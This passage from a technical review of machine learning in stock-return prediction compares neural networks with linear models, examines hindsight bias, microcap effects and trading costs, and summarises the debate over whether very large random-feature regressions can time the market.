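| Principal components | 0.26% | 0.06% | 3.08% | 0.88 |
| Partial least squares | 0.27% | −0.14% | 2.93% | 0.72 |
| A curve for each predictor, no interactions | 0.19% | 0.14% | 2.60% | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.63% | 3.28% | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.52% | 3.09% | 0.81 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.33% | 0.49% | 2.64% | 1.17 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.39% | 0.62% | 2.70% | 1.16 |
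| Network, three hidden layers | 0.40% | 0.70% | 3.40% | 1.20 |
| Network, four hidden layers | 0.39% | 0.67% | 3.60% | 1.35 |
| Network, five hidden layers | 0.36% | 0.64% | 2.79% | 1.15 |

### More predictors or non-linearity?

The networks use 917 more predictors than the three-variable regression and can also fit non-linear patterns. Comparing both with linear models that use all 920 predictors separates these effects. Going from three predictors to 920 raises monthly R² from 0.16% to 0.26% or 0.27%, if the model compresses the predictors first. Allowing interactions raises it to between 0.33% and 0.40%. A model with curves but no interactions reached only 0.19%, so interactions account for most of the non-linear gain, as they did in the same authors' simulation.

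Whether the extra predictors help depends on the linear method. With the elastic net, they lowered R². On the 1,000 largest stocks, the three-variable regression did better than every linear model with more predictors, but the networks beat it by a wide margin. For annual returns, the linear model using principal components did better than three of the five networks.

Gu and colleagues examined their models to see which relationships the linear ones had missed. In the elastic net, predicted returns did not vary with size or volatility. In the three-layer network, a company that falls from the median size to the 20th percentile has an expected return about 2.4 percentage points a year higher. The network also predicts that last month's return will tend to reverse, roughly linearly among small stocks but mainly after a gain among large ones.

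R² against zero is not a pure test of choosing between stocks, because it also rewards a model for knowing that stocks rise on average. Suppose the average stock earns 0.8% a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 17%, which is roughly right for US stocks. Forecasting 0.8% for every stock in every month would then give an R² of

$$\frac{0.8^2}{17^2} \approx 0.22\% ,$$

which is higher than the elastic net's or the three-variable regression's. None of the thirteen models is a constant forecast of this kind.

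The statistical tests also give the networks weaker support than the ranking suggests. Stocks move together, so Gu and colleagues averaged the differences in squared error across stocks each month before applying the Diebold–Mariano test. The networks' statistics were 1.73 to 2.07 against the elastic net, 0.63 to 1.66 against partial least squares and 0.58 to 1.34 against principal components. No network was significantly better than partial least squares or principal components, the two best linear models. Correcting for twelve comparisons raises the threshold for significance to 2.64, and no network was then significantly better than the elastic net or the three-variable regression either.

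### Sharpe ratios of 1.35 and 2.45

A portfolio test depends only on how a model ranks the stocks. At the end of each month, Gu and colleagues sorted stocks by their forecasts, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth. The value-weighted version invests in each stock in proportion to the company's market value, and the equal-weighted version invests the same amount in each.

With value weighting, the four-layer network earned 2.26% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.94% and 0.61 for the three-variable regression. With equal weighting, the Sharpe ratios were 2.45 for the network and 0.83 for the regression. These are the study's most quoted figures, but they are for the network that did best in the test, which an investor could not have identified in advance. Choosing the method with the best validation R² each year would have given only slightly lower Sharpe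 ratios, 1.23 with value weighting and 2.42 with equal weighting.

The value-weighted results suggest that non-linearity matters more than the extra predictors. Principal components raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.27 over the three-variable regression, and the best network added another 0.47. Over 30 years, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.2, so the network's lead over principal components is probably real, but the ranking of the five networks could easily be due to chance.

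By contrast, in the equal-weighted results, where small stocks count as much as large ones, a linear model with all the predictors achieves more than half of the four-layer network's improvement over the three-variable regression. Gu and colleagues adjusted the returns for six well-known patterns (the overall market, company size, value, profitability, investment and momentum), then divided the average remaining return, called alpha, by the standard deviation of the remaining returns. This ratio was 1.30 for the three-variable regression, 1.94 for the linear model, which uses principal components, and 2.40 for the four-layer network.

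### Why three layers did best

The networks' R² rose with depth up to three hidden layers and then fell. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data and the weak signal, compared with tasks such as image recognition, where much deeper networks excel. The decline can't be due to too many weights, because the extra layers add very few. The first hidden layer has 32 units and needs 921 × 32 = 29,472 weights. Each further layer has half as many units as the one before, so going from one layer to five adds fewer than 700 weights, or about 2%.

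Training difficulty is a more likely cause. The five-layer network's last hidden layer has only two units, which limits the information that can reach the output, and the gradients that adjust the weights can vanish or explode as they pass back through many layers. The differences are also tiny, with Diebold–Mariano statistics of 0.59 for three layers against one and 0.92 for three layers against five. The four-layer network had the best annual R² and Sharpe ratio.

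Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, tested this with networks of up to 20 layers. In an ordinary network, each layer replaces the output of the one before. In a residual network, a layer adds a correction to it:

$$h_d = h_{d-1} + g_d(h_{d-1}) .$$

If the correction $g_d$ is zero, the layer outputs its input unchanged, so a deep residual network can always reproduce a shallower one. Peng and Wang used 153 company characteristics and eight market-wide variables as predictors, and tested the forecasts on returns from February 1987 to December 2023. They trained each design with ten random seeds and averaged the forecasts. The table gives the average value-weighted Sharpe ratio across designs of similar depth.

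| Network | 1–5 layers | 6–10 layers | 11–20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' design | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The same with residual layers | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Peng and Wang's design | 1.84 | 1.47 | 0.89 |
| The same with residual layers | 1.92 | 1.94 | 2.07 |

The ordinary networks got worse with depth but the residual ones did not, which supports the view that training was the problem. About half of the designs with 11 to 20 layers forecast the same return for every stock, and Peng and Wang left these out of the average, so the first row overstates how well deep networks did.

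Depth mattered less than the other changes Peng and Wang made. Their design rescales signals between layers differently, lets units pass on weak negative signals, adds dropout, and replaces the lasso-style penalty on the weights with a ridge-style one. Together, these changes roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio of shallow networks, whereas making residual networks deeper added only 0.15. The improvement fits Shen and Xiu's finding that ridge-style penalties suit weak signals, but Peng and Wang changed several things at once, so the effect of the penalty alone is unclear. They also compared networks only with other networks, so the gain over a penalised regression on the same inputs is unknown.

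### A rerun with stronger linear models

Barendse and Cheng did include such regressions in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026). They used Gu and colleagues' 94 characteristics, market-wide variables and industry indicators, and extended the test period to December 2021. They kept the five network designs but added a ridge-style penalty and averaged three trained networks for each design. Their portfolio weights stocks equally and uses a slightly smoothed version of the top-and-bottom-tenth rule. The Sharpe ratios are before costs.

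| Model | Monthly R² against zero | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.20% | 0.79 |
| Elastic net | 0.30% | 1.69 |
| Principal components | 0.24% | 1.62 |
| Partial least squares | 0.24% | 1.88 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.33% | 2.20 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.12% | 1.47 |
| Network, three hidden layers | 0.16% | 0.95 |
| Network, four hidden layers | 0.07% | 0.11 |
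| Network, five hidden layers | 0.08% | −0.01 |

The network with a single hidden layer still came first, but the other four networks had lower R² than every linear model. The four-layer network, which had the highest Sharpe ratio in the original study, earned almost nothing.

Most of the improvement over the three-variable regression now comes from the extra predictors. Partial least squares raised the Sharpe ratio by 1.09, and the best network added another 0.32. Barendse and Cheng tested each strategy against passive stock indices, but not the network against the linear models. The two ratios have standard errors of 0.22 and 0.25, so a difference of 0.32 could be luck.

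Barendse and Cheng's elastic net had nearly three times the R² that Gu and colleagues reported for theirs. One difference is that Barendse and Cheng minimised ordinary squared errors, whereas Gu and colleagues used a loss that gives less weight to very large errors. That may not explain the gap, because Gu and colleagues found that their loss worked better on their data. The networks' lead over a penalised regression depends heavily on how researchers fit both models.

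Barendse and Cheng mainly wanted to estimate what a portfolio rule would earn if someone knew the true expected returns, and to measure the uncertainty in that estimate. Their correction raised the two-layer network's Sharpe ratio from 1.47 to 1.94 and hardly changed the one-layer network's. Investors have only the estimated forecasts, so the uncorrected ratios in the table are the ones that matter for comparing models.

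### Predictors chosen with hindsight

All these studies use predictors that researchers published because they had predicted returns in past data. In 2008, for example, Cooper, Gulen and Schill reported that companies whose assets grow quickly tend to have low returns later. A model that starts training on data from 1957 and trades from 1987 can use asset growth from the start, although few investors would have singled it out before the mid-2000s. The forecasts are out of sample for the model's coefficients, but researchers chose the predictors with later knowledge.

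This can make worthless signals look impressive. Suppose researchers test 1,000 of them over 30 years and publish those that predict returns in the expected direction with a t-statistic of about 2 or more. Roughly 25 will pass by luck, each with a Sharpe ratio of at least about $2/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.37$. If these 25 signals are uncorrelated, a portfolio that combines them has a Sharpe ratio of at least $0.37 \times \sqrt{25} \approx 1.8$ over those years, and an expected Sharpe ratio of zero afterwards. Real predictors overlap with one another and many have a sound economic basis, so this example exaggerates the problem.

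Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, tested how well boosted trees predict stock returns when nobody selects the predictors. They combined items from companies' financial statements in every way that a fixed set of rules allowed, which produced more than 18,000 signals. An investor in 1987 could have built the same list. They trained the trees on these signals and tested the forecasts from 1987 to 2019. They ran a second test with monthly returns from the past ten years, excluding the most recent month.

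| Predictors (boosted trees) | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted | Monthly return after costs, equal-weighted | Monthly return after costs, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 accounting signals | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.73% | 0.25% |
| Past returns | 1.04 | 0.46 | −0.97% | −0.29% |

Neural networks did worse than the trees on the accounting signals, and their value-weighted returns were not statistically significant. On past returns, shallow networks matched the trees and deep ones did much worse.

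Poor programs could produce a weak result, so Li and colleagues ran the same methods on the characteristics that Gu and colleagues had used. Equal-weighted portfolios based on boosted trees and shallow networks then earned more than 3.5% a month, with Sharpe ratios between 2.35 and 2.95. With another collection of published predictors, the trees reached a Sharpe ratio of 3.68. Since the methods were the same, the difference must come from the predictors. Li and colleagues conclude that choosing predictors with hindsight probably inflates the published results.

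They also tested other explanations. Their signals leave out one of the strongest predictors, short-term reversal, which is the tendency of last month's winners to fall back. But removing reversal from the published set reduced the monthly return only from 3.57% to 3.04%. Smaller sets of signals based on the most prominent accounting items did no better, so the number of signals was not the problem either.

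Hindsight is therefore a likely cause of much of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Published predictors also cover more kinds of information. Gu and colleagues found that some of the most useful predictors were trading volume and other measures of how easily a stock trades, which aren't in financial statements or past returns. An investor in 1987 could have used some of these measures. The published set also lets a model combine financial statements, past returns and trading conditions, whereas Li and colleagues tested financial statements and past returns separately.

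One reply to the whole objection is that Gu and colleagues set out to measure risk premiums, the extra return investors require for holding riskier assets. If investors in 1970 required more from companies with a certain characteristic, the premium existed whether or not anyone had written a paper about it. A researcher measuring it today may use everything known today, just as a historian may use documents that were secret at the time. Li and colleagues accept this and limit their criticism to claims about what investors could have earned.

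The reply does not account for luck in how the characteristics were selected. If a characteristic became famous partly because it happened to predict returns between 1987 and 2016, an R² for those years overstates the premium too. Gu and colleagues added five simulated noise predictors and found that their models gave them little weight. This shows that the models can discard ordinary noise, but it does not protect against noise that researchers had already selected because it fit the same decades well.

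Researchers disagree about how many published predictors are flukes. Zhu and Cai's 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, contrasts two replication projects. In 2020, Hou and colleagues reconstructed 452 published patterns and found that most failed standard significance tests. In 2022, Chen and Zimmermann reproduced nearly all of 319 patterns. The projects differ in their definitions, their treatment of very small companies and their thresholds. Even a result that can be reproduced in its original period may not last. Zhu and Cai cite a 2016 study in which McLean and Pontiff found that returns to published predictors fell after the original sample ended, especially after publication. In Gu and colleagues' test, the short positions of every strategy earned roughly nothing after 2000.

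Choosing predictors with hindsight affects how good these results look more clearly than it affects the comparison between networks and linear models, because both receive the same predictors. Researchers usually test characteristics one at a time to see whether they predict returns, so the selection may even favour linear models, which don't need interactions between predictors. Still, a network's advantage on published predictors may not carry over to signals that nobody has selected, as the poor results of Li and colleagues' networks on accounting signals suggest.

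### Small companies and trading costs

Small companies seem to explain the gap between equal-weighted and value-weighted results in all these studies. Microcaps, the smallest listed companies, make up a large share of the stocks but very little of the market's value, and they are expensive to trade and hard to sell short. When Gu and colleagues left out stocks below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange, the four-layer network's equal-weighted Sharpe ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.69.

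Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, found that much of the profit from deep learning comes from stocks that are hard to trade and from periods of high volatility. The table shows equal-weighted monthly returns for 1987–2017 from their *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*. The network is Gu and colleagues' three-layer design, and alpha is its return after adjusting for the same six patterns as before. The linear model is ordinary least squares without a penalty.

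| Stocks included | Network return | Network alpha | Least-squares return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% | 1.22% |
| No microcaps | 1.24% | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| Only companies with a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% | 0.44% |
| Rated companies, no downgrades | 0.67% | −0.03% | 0.51% |

Without microcaps, the network's return halves and most of its alpha disappears. The linear model's return falls by even more, 61%, so small companies do not explain why the network beats it. However, least squares without a penalty is a weak baseline, with an R² of −3.46% in the original study.

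Part of the network's loss in performance comes from training on microcaps. These very small stocks made up 64% of the companies in the sample in 1987, so a network trained on all stocks mostly learns what works for them. When Avramov and colleagues excluded microcaps from training, the network's return on the remaining stocks rose from 1.24% to 1.51% a month, and its alpha rose from 0.35% to 0.66%.

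The last row of the table leaves out each company from twelve months before a credit downgrade until twelve months after. Investors couldn't have applied this filter, because nobody knows a year ahead which companies will be downgraded. It also removes many of the losing stocks that the network had correctly chosen to sell short. The stocks with the lowest forecasts earned 0.06% a month among all rated companies and 1.10% after the filter. The row therefore shows that the network profits from companies in trouble, but it can't be used to estimate what a cautious investor would have earned.

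Gu and colleagues' networks had a higher R² among the 1,000 largest companies, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for their argument that the networks do more than exploit small, illiquid stocks. Large stocks are less volatile, so forecasting just their average return gives a higher R². If their excess return averaged 0.7% a month with a standard deviation of 11%, always forecasting 0.7% would give an R² of about 0.4%, more than half of the best network's 0.70%. Li and colleagues found that their strategies' returns among large stocks were only marginally significant, and in some cases not significant.

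Portfolios built from the networks' forecasts also trade a lot. In Gu and colleagues' tests, monthly turnover was 127% for the four-layer network and 58% for the three-variable regression. But turnover was about the same for principal components, at 126%, and higher for the elastic net, at 152%. Trading costs can therefore widen a network's lead over a linear model that uses the same predictors. In Li and colleagues' tests, these costs took 1.07 percentage points a month from the value-weighted strategy based on past returns. If Gu and colleagues' portfolios had lost the same amount, the network's return would have fallen from 2.26% to about 1.2% a month, and that of principal components from 1.22% to 0.15%.

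In these studies, the models learn to forecast returns, and researchers account for trading costs only afterwards. Zhu and Cai describe work by Jensen and colleagues (2026) showing that such models favour short-lived signals that are expensive to trade. Including costs in the training objective changes which predictors a model relies on, because a weaker signal that lasts for months can earn more after costs than a strong one that fades in weeks.

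## Forecasts of the whole market and the dispute over very large models

Each month adds thousands of new returns to a study of individual stocks but only one to a study of the whole market. US data since 1930 contain about 1,090 monthly market returns. By the earlier rule of thumb, a forecast needs an R² of about 1.4% to show a reliable improvement over zero in a sample that size. Yet the boldest claim for very large models is that a regression with 12,000 coefficients, trained on only 12 months of data, can time the market.

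### The historical average and its challengers

In 2008, Goyal and Welch tested linear regressions that predicted the US market's return from variables economists had proposed, such as dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. Out-of-sample R² was consistently negative, and they concluded that the models would not have helped an investor time the market. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov updated the study in 2024. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies as finding that most standard predictors have little forecasting ability out of sample. It adds that the linear models did worse after 1974, probably because many predictors had worked only in the samples where researchers discovered them.

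Ho and Lin (2026), in *Machine Learning May not Outperform ARMAX in Forecasting Stock Returns*, compared machine learning with a linear model, ARMAX, on monthly returns of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from March 1959 to December 2024. ARMAX adds outside predictors to the past returns and past errors of an ARMA model. Ho and Lin took these predictors from a 1986 model that links stock returns to macroeconomic and financial conditions. In Diebold–Mariano tests, the best machine-learning method did not outperform the best ARMAX model. The average forecast of all the ARMAX models also beat the average forecast of all the machine-learning methods. Ho and Lin suggest that the past errors in ARMAX capture correlation between successive months better than past returns alone, which the other methods used.

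The sample has about 790 months. Even if all of them had been used for testing, the study could have reliably detected only an R² improvement of roughly 2% or more. It is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for machine learning on this index, but it could easily have missed a small one.

### Twelve thousand features from fifteen predictors

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; *Journal of Finance*, 2024) that earlier models of the market had been too small. They used 14 of Goyal and Welch's predictors plus the previous month's market return, with data from 1926 to 2020. They divided each market return by the standard deviation of the preceding 12 months' returns, and each predictor by its standard deviation up to that date.

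Next they turned the 15 predictors, $G_t$, into thousands of non-linear features. For each pair of features, they drew a list of 15 random weights $\omega_i$ from a normal distribution and computed

$$\sin(\gamma\,\omega_i^\top G_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\gamma\,\omega_i^\top G_t), \qquad \gamma = 2 .$$

With 6,000 draws, this gives 12,000 features. Each month they fitted a ridge regression, without an intercept, to the last 12 returns and forecast the next one. They invested in the market in proportion to the forecast, selling it short when the forecast was negative. They repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the scores.

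The resulting forecast has the form

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \sum_i \left[a_i \sin(\gamma\,\omega_i^\top G_t) + b_i\cos(\gamma\,\omega_i^\top G_t)\right] ,$$

which is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, whose units use a sine or cosine as their non-linear function. Kelly and colleagues call this a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights. In an ordinary network, training adjusts both sets. Here the $\omega_i$ keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights $a_i$ and $b_i$. The forecast is linear in those weights, so ridge regression finds the best ones exactly. The drawback is that the network can't shape its features to suit the data, so it needs a great many of them. Results for this design say little about LSTMs or transformers, which learn their features.

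### The argument for size

Let $c = P/T$ be the number of features divided by the number of training months. When $c$ is close to one, the regression can fit the training returns exactly, but usually only with enormous coefficients, which make its forecasts extreme. When $c$ is above one, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit exactly. Ridgeless regression, which is ridge regression with a vanishingly small penalty, uses the set whose coefficients are smallest overall. With more features, there are more ways to fit the same 12 returns, so smaller coefficients are enough, the forecasts become less extreme, and the error falls a second time. Researchers call this "double descent".

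A model with more features can also approximate the unknown true relationship between the predictors and returns more closely. Kelly and colleagues prove that, with the right ridge penalty, both expected R² and the expected Sharpe ratio rise as the model includes more of the relevant features. They assume that the noise is independent over time and that the signal is spread evenly across the features. A small model would do better if it had exactly the right form, but they argue that this never happens in practice. Kelly (2025) advises in the slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, "Use the largest P you can compute".

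They also argue that R² is a poor guide to a forecast's value. Suppose the true expected return explains a share $\rho$ of the variance, and a model always forecasts $k$ times that expected return. Its R² against zero is

$$R^2 = \rho\,(2k-k^2) .$$

If $\rho = 1\%$ and $k = 3$, R² is −3%, although the model's timing is perfect. An investor who followed it would hold positions three times too large, which would not change the Sharpe ratio.

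### A Sharpe ratio of 0.47

The table compares the 12,000-feature model with linear regressions on the original 15 predictors. The information ratio here uses the returns left after adjusting for market exposure, so it measures what a strategy adds to holding the market.

| Training window | Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Linear, almost no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 (−1.6) |
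| | Linear, strong ridge penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 (3.1) |
| | 12,000 features, strong ridge penalty | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 (2.9) |
| 60 months | Linear, strong ridge penalty | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 (0.9) |
| | 12,000 features, strong ridge penalty | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 (2.3) |
| 120 months | Linear, strong ridge penalty | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 (1.2) |
| | 12,000 features, strong ridge penalty | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 (2.2) |

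The first row is an extreme case of Goyal and Welch's finding, since 15 predictors and 12 months of data put $c$ close to one. A strong penalty fixes most of the problem without any non-linear features. With 12 months of data, the penalised linear model and the large model have nearly the same Sharpe and information ratios. The large model has an advantage with longer windows, where only its information ratio is significant. It also adds to the linear strategy, with information ratios of 0.24 to 0.27 relative to it, so the two strategies take different positions.

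The paper's introduction describes 0.47 as an improvement over holding the market, but in the table it is the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. Guo and colleagues put the market's Sharpe ratio at 0.51 for 1931–2020, so the strategy alone did slightly worse than buying and holding. It could still be useful in combination with the market, since an investor who knew the best mix in advance could have raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about $\sqrt{0.51^2+0.31^2} \approx 0.60$, before costs.

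The positive R² doesn't show timing ability either. Kelly and colleagues' theory sets the market's average return to zero, which makes zero the natural benchmark. But the standardised returns in their regressions averaged about 0.16 a month, with a standard deviation close to one. A constant forecast of 0.16 would have had an R² of roughly 2% against zero, more than three times the large model's.

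Kelly and colleagues found further signs of skill in the strategy's behaviour. It rarely sold the market short and cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. However, its information ratio in 1975–2020 was only about half that in 1930–1974. A companion paper by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, also reports gains from complexity in foreign shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates.

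### Nagel: a momentum rule built into the method

By August 2025, at least six papers had challenged the result, according to Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. The most detailed explanation of what the model does comes from Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. When features outnumber training months, a ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the training returns:

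$$\hat r_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k\, r_{t+1-k} .$$

The weights depend on how closely the predictors today resemble the predictors before each of those returns. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months whose predictors are a distance $d$ apart is approximately

$$e^{-\gamma^2 d^2/2} = e^{-2d^2} .$$

A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.61, and a distance of 1 gives 0.14. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. Its return gets the most weight, which makes this a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, the distances grow and the weights shrink, so the strategy also invests less in turbulent times. The model can do both without learning that momentum works.

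Kelly and colleagues also rescale each feature within the training window. *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) proves that this rescaling changes the similarity measure. Nagel found that a small adjustment to the formula accounts for most of the rescaling's effect. The adjusted formula's forecasts have a correlation of 0.93 with the original model's.

Nagel then wrote down a rule with no fitted coefficients:

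$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{v_t}\cdot\frac{12\,r_t + 11\,r_{t-1} + \dots + 2\,r_{t-10} + r_{t-11}}{78} ,$$

where $v_t$ is the variance over the past year, averaged across the 15 predictors. The weight on past returns falls from 15% for the latest month to 1% for the oldest. The table compares this rule with the 12,000-feature model on real data and in two experiments.

| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features (t-statistic) | Information ratio, simple rule (t-statistic) |
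|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Artificial returns that tend to reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Actual returns, scrambled predictors | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

On the actual data, adjusting for the simple rule removes about two thirds of the large model's average abnormal return and lowers its t-statistic to 0.9. Nearly all the gains of both strategies came before 1980.

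In the first experiment, Nagel added noise to the returns so that gains tended to precede losses. The large model kept betting on momentum and lost money. The correlation between one month's return and the next was only about −0.12, too weak for any method to detect from 12 observations. The test is therefore harsh, but it shows that the bet on momentum comes from the method, not from the training returns.

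In the second experiment, Nagel randomly flipped the sign of each month's surprise in every predictor. This removed any simple link between a predictor's direction and later returns but preserved how slowly the predictors move and when they are volatile. The large model's information ratio hardly changed.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They ran their own test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility. According to Nagel, the large model no longer performed well with these predictors, as the momentum explanation would also predict. Together, the two experiments suggest that the timing of volatility in the predictors matters much more than their direction.

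According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud also object that nobody used Nagel's rule before the large model revealed it. That is a fair objection to treating the rule as something an investor in 1930 would have known, but it doesn't weaken the rule as a description of what the large model was doing. They think predictor volatility describes the model's behaviour more accurately than momentum. In Guo and colleagues' tests, holding more of the market when the predictors were less volatile had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 over 1931–2020, without using past returns.

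Kelly and colleagues had already compared their model with a 12-month momentum strategy and found that momentum did not explain its profits. Removing the lagged market return, the long-term bond return or the gap between corporate and government bond returns reduced R² the most, so they argued that the model learns from predictors that change quickly. These predictors would also have a large influence under Nagel's account, because they do the most to determine which months look alike.

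### Averaging and the missing intercept

Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned the Sharpe ratios that Kelly and colleagues reported, because they are averages over 1,000 sets of random weights. But an investor could average the 1,000 forecasts, which would usually do at least as well. Nagel found that for the largest models, different random weights lead to almost the same forecast, so the averaging makes little difference.

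Averaging forecasts before scoring them matters much more for small models. The performance of a model with two random features depends largely on luck, so the average score of 1,000 such models is poor. In 2025, Buncic averaged the forecasts first, and performance no longer rose with the number of features. This undermines the claim that an investor needs a large regression. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a large model. In a sense they are right, since 1,000 two-feature models use 2,000 features in total. But combining many small forecasts is a long-established linear technique, and it avoids estimating thousands of coefficients jointly.

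Berk and Buncic also criticised the missing intercept. Without one, the regression forecasts zero when all its features are zero, and it can capture the market's positive average return only by using the features in place of an intercept. Kelly and Malamud reply that the average return is close to zero, at 0.7% a month. Guo and colleagues point out that the regressions used standardised returns, whose average of 0.16 has a t-statistic of 5.

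They tested the effect by subtracting each feature's average over the training window, so that the features could no longer stand in for a constant. Without an intercept, the large model's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12, and restoring the intercept brought it back to 0.45. The model's performance therefore depended on having some way to track the average return of the last 12 months.

Berk's broadest complaint is about the research question, so it does not depend on any of these choices, and better forecasts would not answer it. In *aqrs hard to believe study spurs clash* (2025), a repost of a news report, Berk calls the paper "virtually useless" because the forecasts reveal nothing about what drives returns.

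### Noisy predictors

Cartea, Jin and Shi argued in 2025 that errors in measuring the predictors can limit the benefit of complexity. A rough calculation suggests why non-linear features might be especially vulnerable. If each predictor is measured with an independent error whose standard deviation is a fifth of the predictor's own, about 96% of the variation in each measured predictor still comes from its true value. But a random feature multiplies 15 measured predictors by random weights, adds the results, doubles the total and takes the sine. The combined errors typically shift the sine by about a quarter of a cycle, so only around 9% of the feature's variation reflects the true predictors.

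Adding more features doesn't remove this problem if they all use the same badly measured inputs. Heavy shrinkage would reduce it, as would a smaller $\gamma$, which makes the features smoother. Kelly and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with $\gamma$ at 0.5 and 1, so their result is unlikely to depend on one particular setting.

### Guo and colleagues: double descent without a signal

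Guo and colleagues show that a larger model can have smaller errors even when there is nothing to learn. If the features are uncorrelated, equally variable and useless, the ridgeless model's expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c-1} \qquad\text{for } c > 1 .$$

The excess error equals the noise when there are twice as many features as months, and falls to 0.1% of the noise when there are 1,000 times as many. It falls because the useless features increasingly cancel out, leaving the average return as the forecast. Guo and colleagues also prove that the best ridge penalty in this case is infinite, which makes the forecast exactly equal to that average.

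They reran the 12-month test with an intercept, averaging the returns over 100 sets of random weights. The table shows annualised Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average return of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 15 predictors, linear, strong ridge penalty | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, strong ridge penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
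| 12,000 features, almost no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen each month | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The large model had an R² between −2% and 0% against the 12-month average, and its returns correlated at 0.82 to 0.98 with those of a strategy based on that average. After Guo and colleagues adjusted for that strategy, no version of the model had a significant abnormal return. Replacing the features with random blocks from other periods left the Sharpe ratio at about 0.43.

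Guo and colleagues call their benchmark the historical average, but it is a 12-month average, which is very different from the long-run mean that the term usually refers to. Using it means investing more after a good year, which is a simple momentum strategy, so their finding is close to Nagel's. The 12-month average is also a poor forecast by squared error, so matching its R² doesn't show that a model forecasts well. If returns were independent, estimating the mean from 12 months would add about 8% to the error variance, and a forecast of zero would do better.

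Part of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Each month, they chose the penalty that best predicted the latest return in the training window, and this picked the largest available penalty 48% of the time. They take this as a sign that the features have no value. But a single return is so noisy that the method would often pick the largest or smallest penalty even if the features had value. The 12-month average also explains less of Kelly and colleagues' original model, which has no intercept. That model's abnormal return after adjusting for the average had a t-statistic of about 1.8 or 1.9, just short of significance at the 5% level.

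### How much history to use

A 12-month window may help because it contains no outdated data. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides forecast error into three parts: error from using too simple a model, from estimating it on limited data, and from changes in the market since the training period. A complex model reduces the first but needs a longer history to control the second, and a longer history can increase the third. The paper's method compares candidate models trained on different lengths of history and chooses the model and the window together.

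They tested it on 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016. Its R² against a forecast of zero was 4.9%, compared with about 4.3% for the best fixed window. The monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.33 (about 1.04 to 1.14 annualized). With 27 years of data, each monthly ratio has a standard error of nearly 0.06, so the difference is modest.

The gains varied between recessions. In 1990, the method had an R² of 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long windows. In 2008, its R² was 4.1%, only slightly above the best long window's 3.9%. Three recessions are too few to establish a pattern, but the results count against always using the largest model. Kelly and Malamud acknowledge that their theory assumes a stable market and call for research on models that can handle sudden changes.

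### Agreement on the mathematics, disagreement over learning

Both sides accept that a regression with far more coefficients than observations can make sensible forecasts, and that the number of coefficients is a poor measure of its complexity. Kelly and Malamud distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity. Guo and colleagues calculate that their 12,000-feature model, with the penalty chosen each month, typically behaved as if it had about 2.5 coefficients, including the intercept. In both sides' results, market timing is also much weaker after about 1975.

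Nagel thinks a large model probably does learn something when it is trained on many stocks over 360 months, because it can find similar companies in earlier decades. Even then, a model may not need to use every candidate factor. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, searched 432 million candidate factors and found that a portfolio using at most 180 of them had a Sharpe ratio of 3.59, compared with 3.53 for one using them all.

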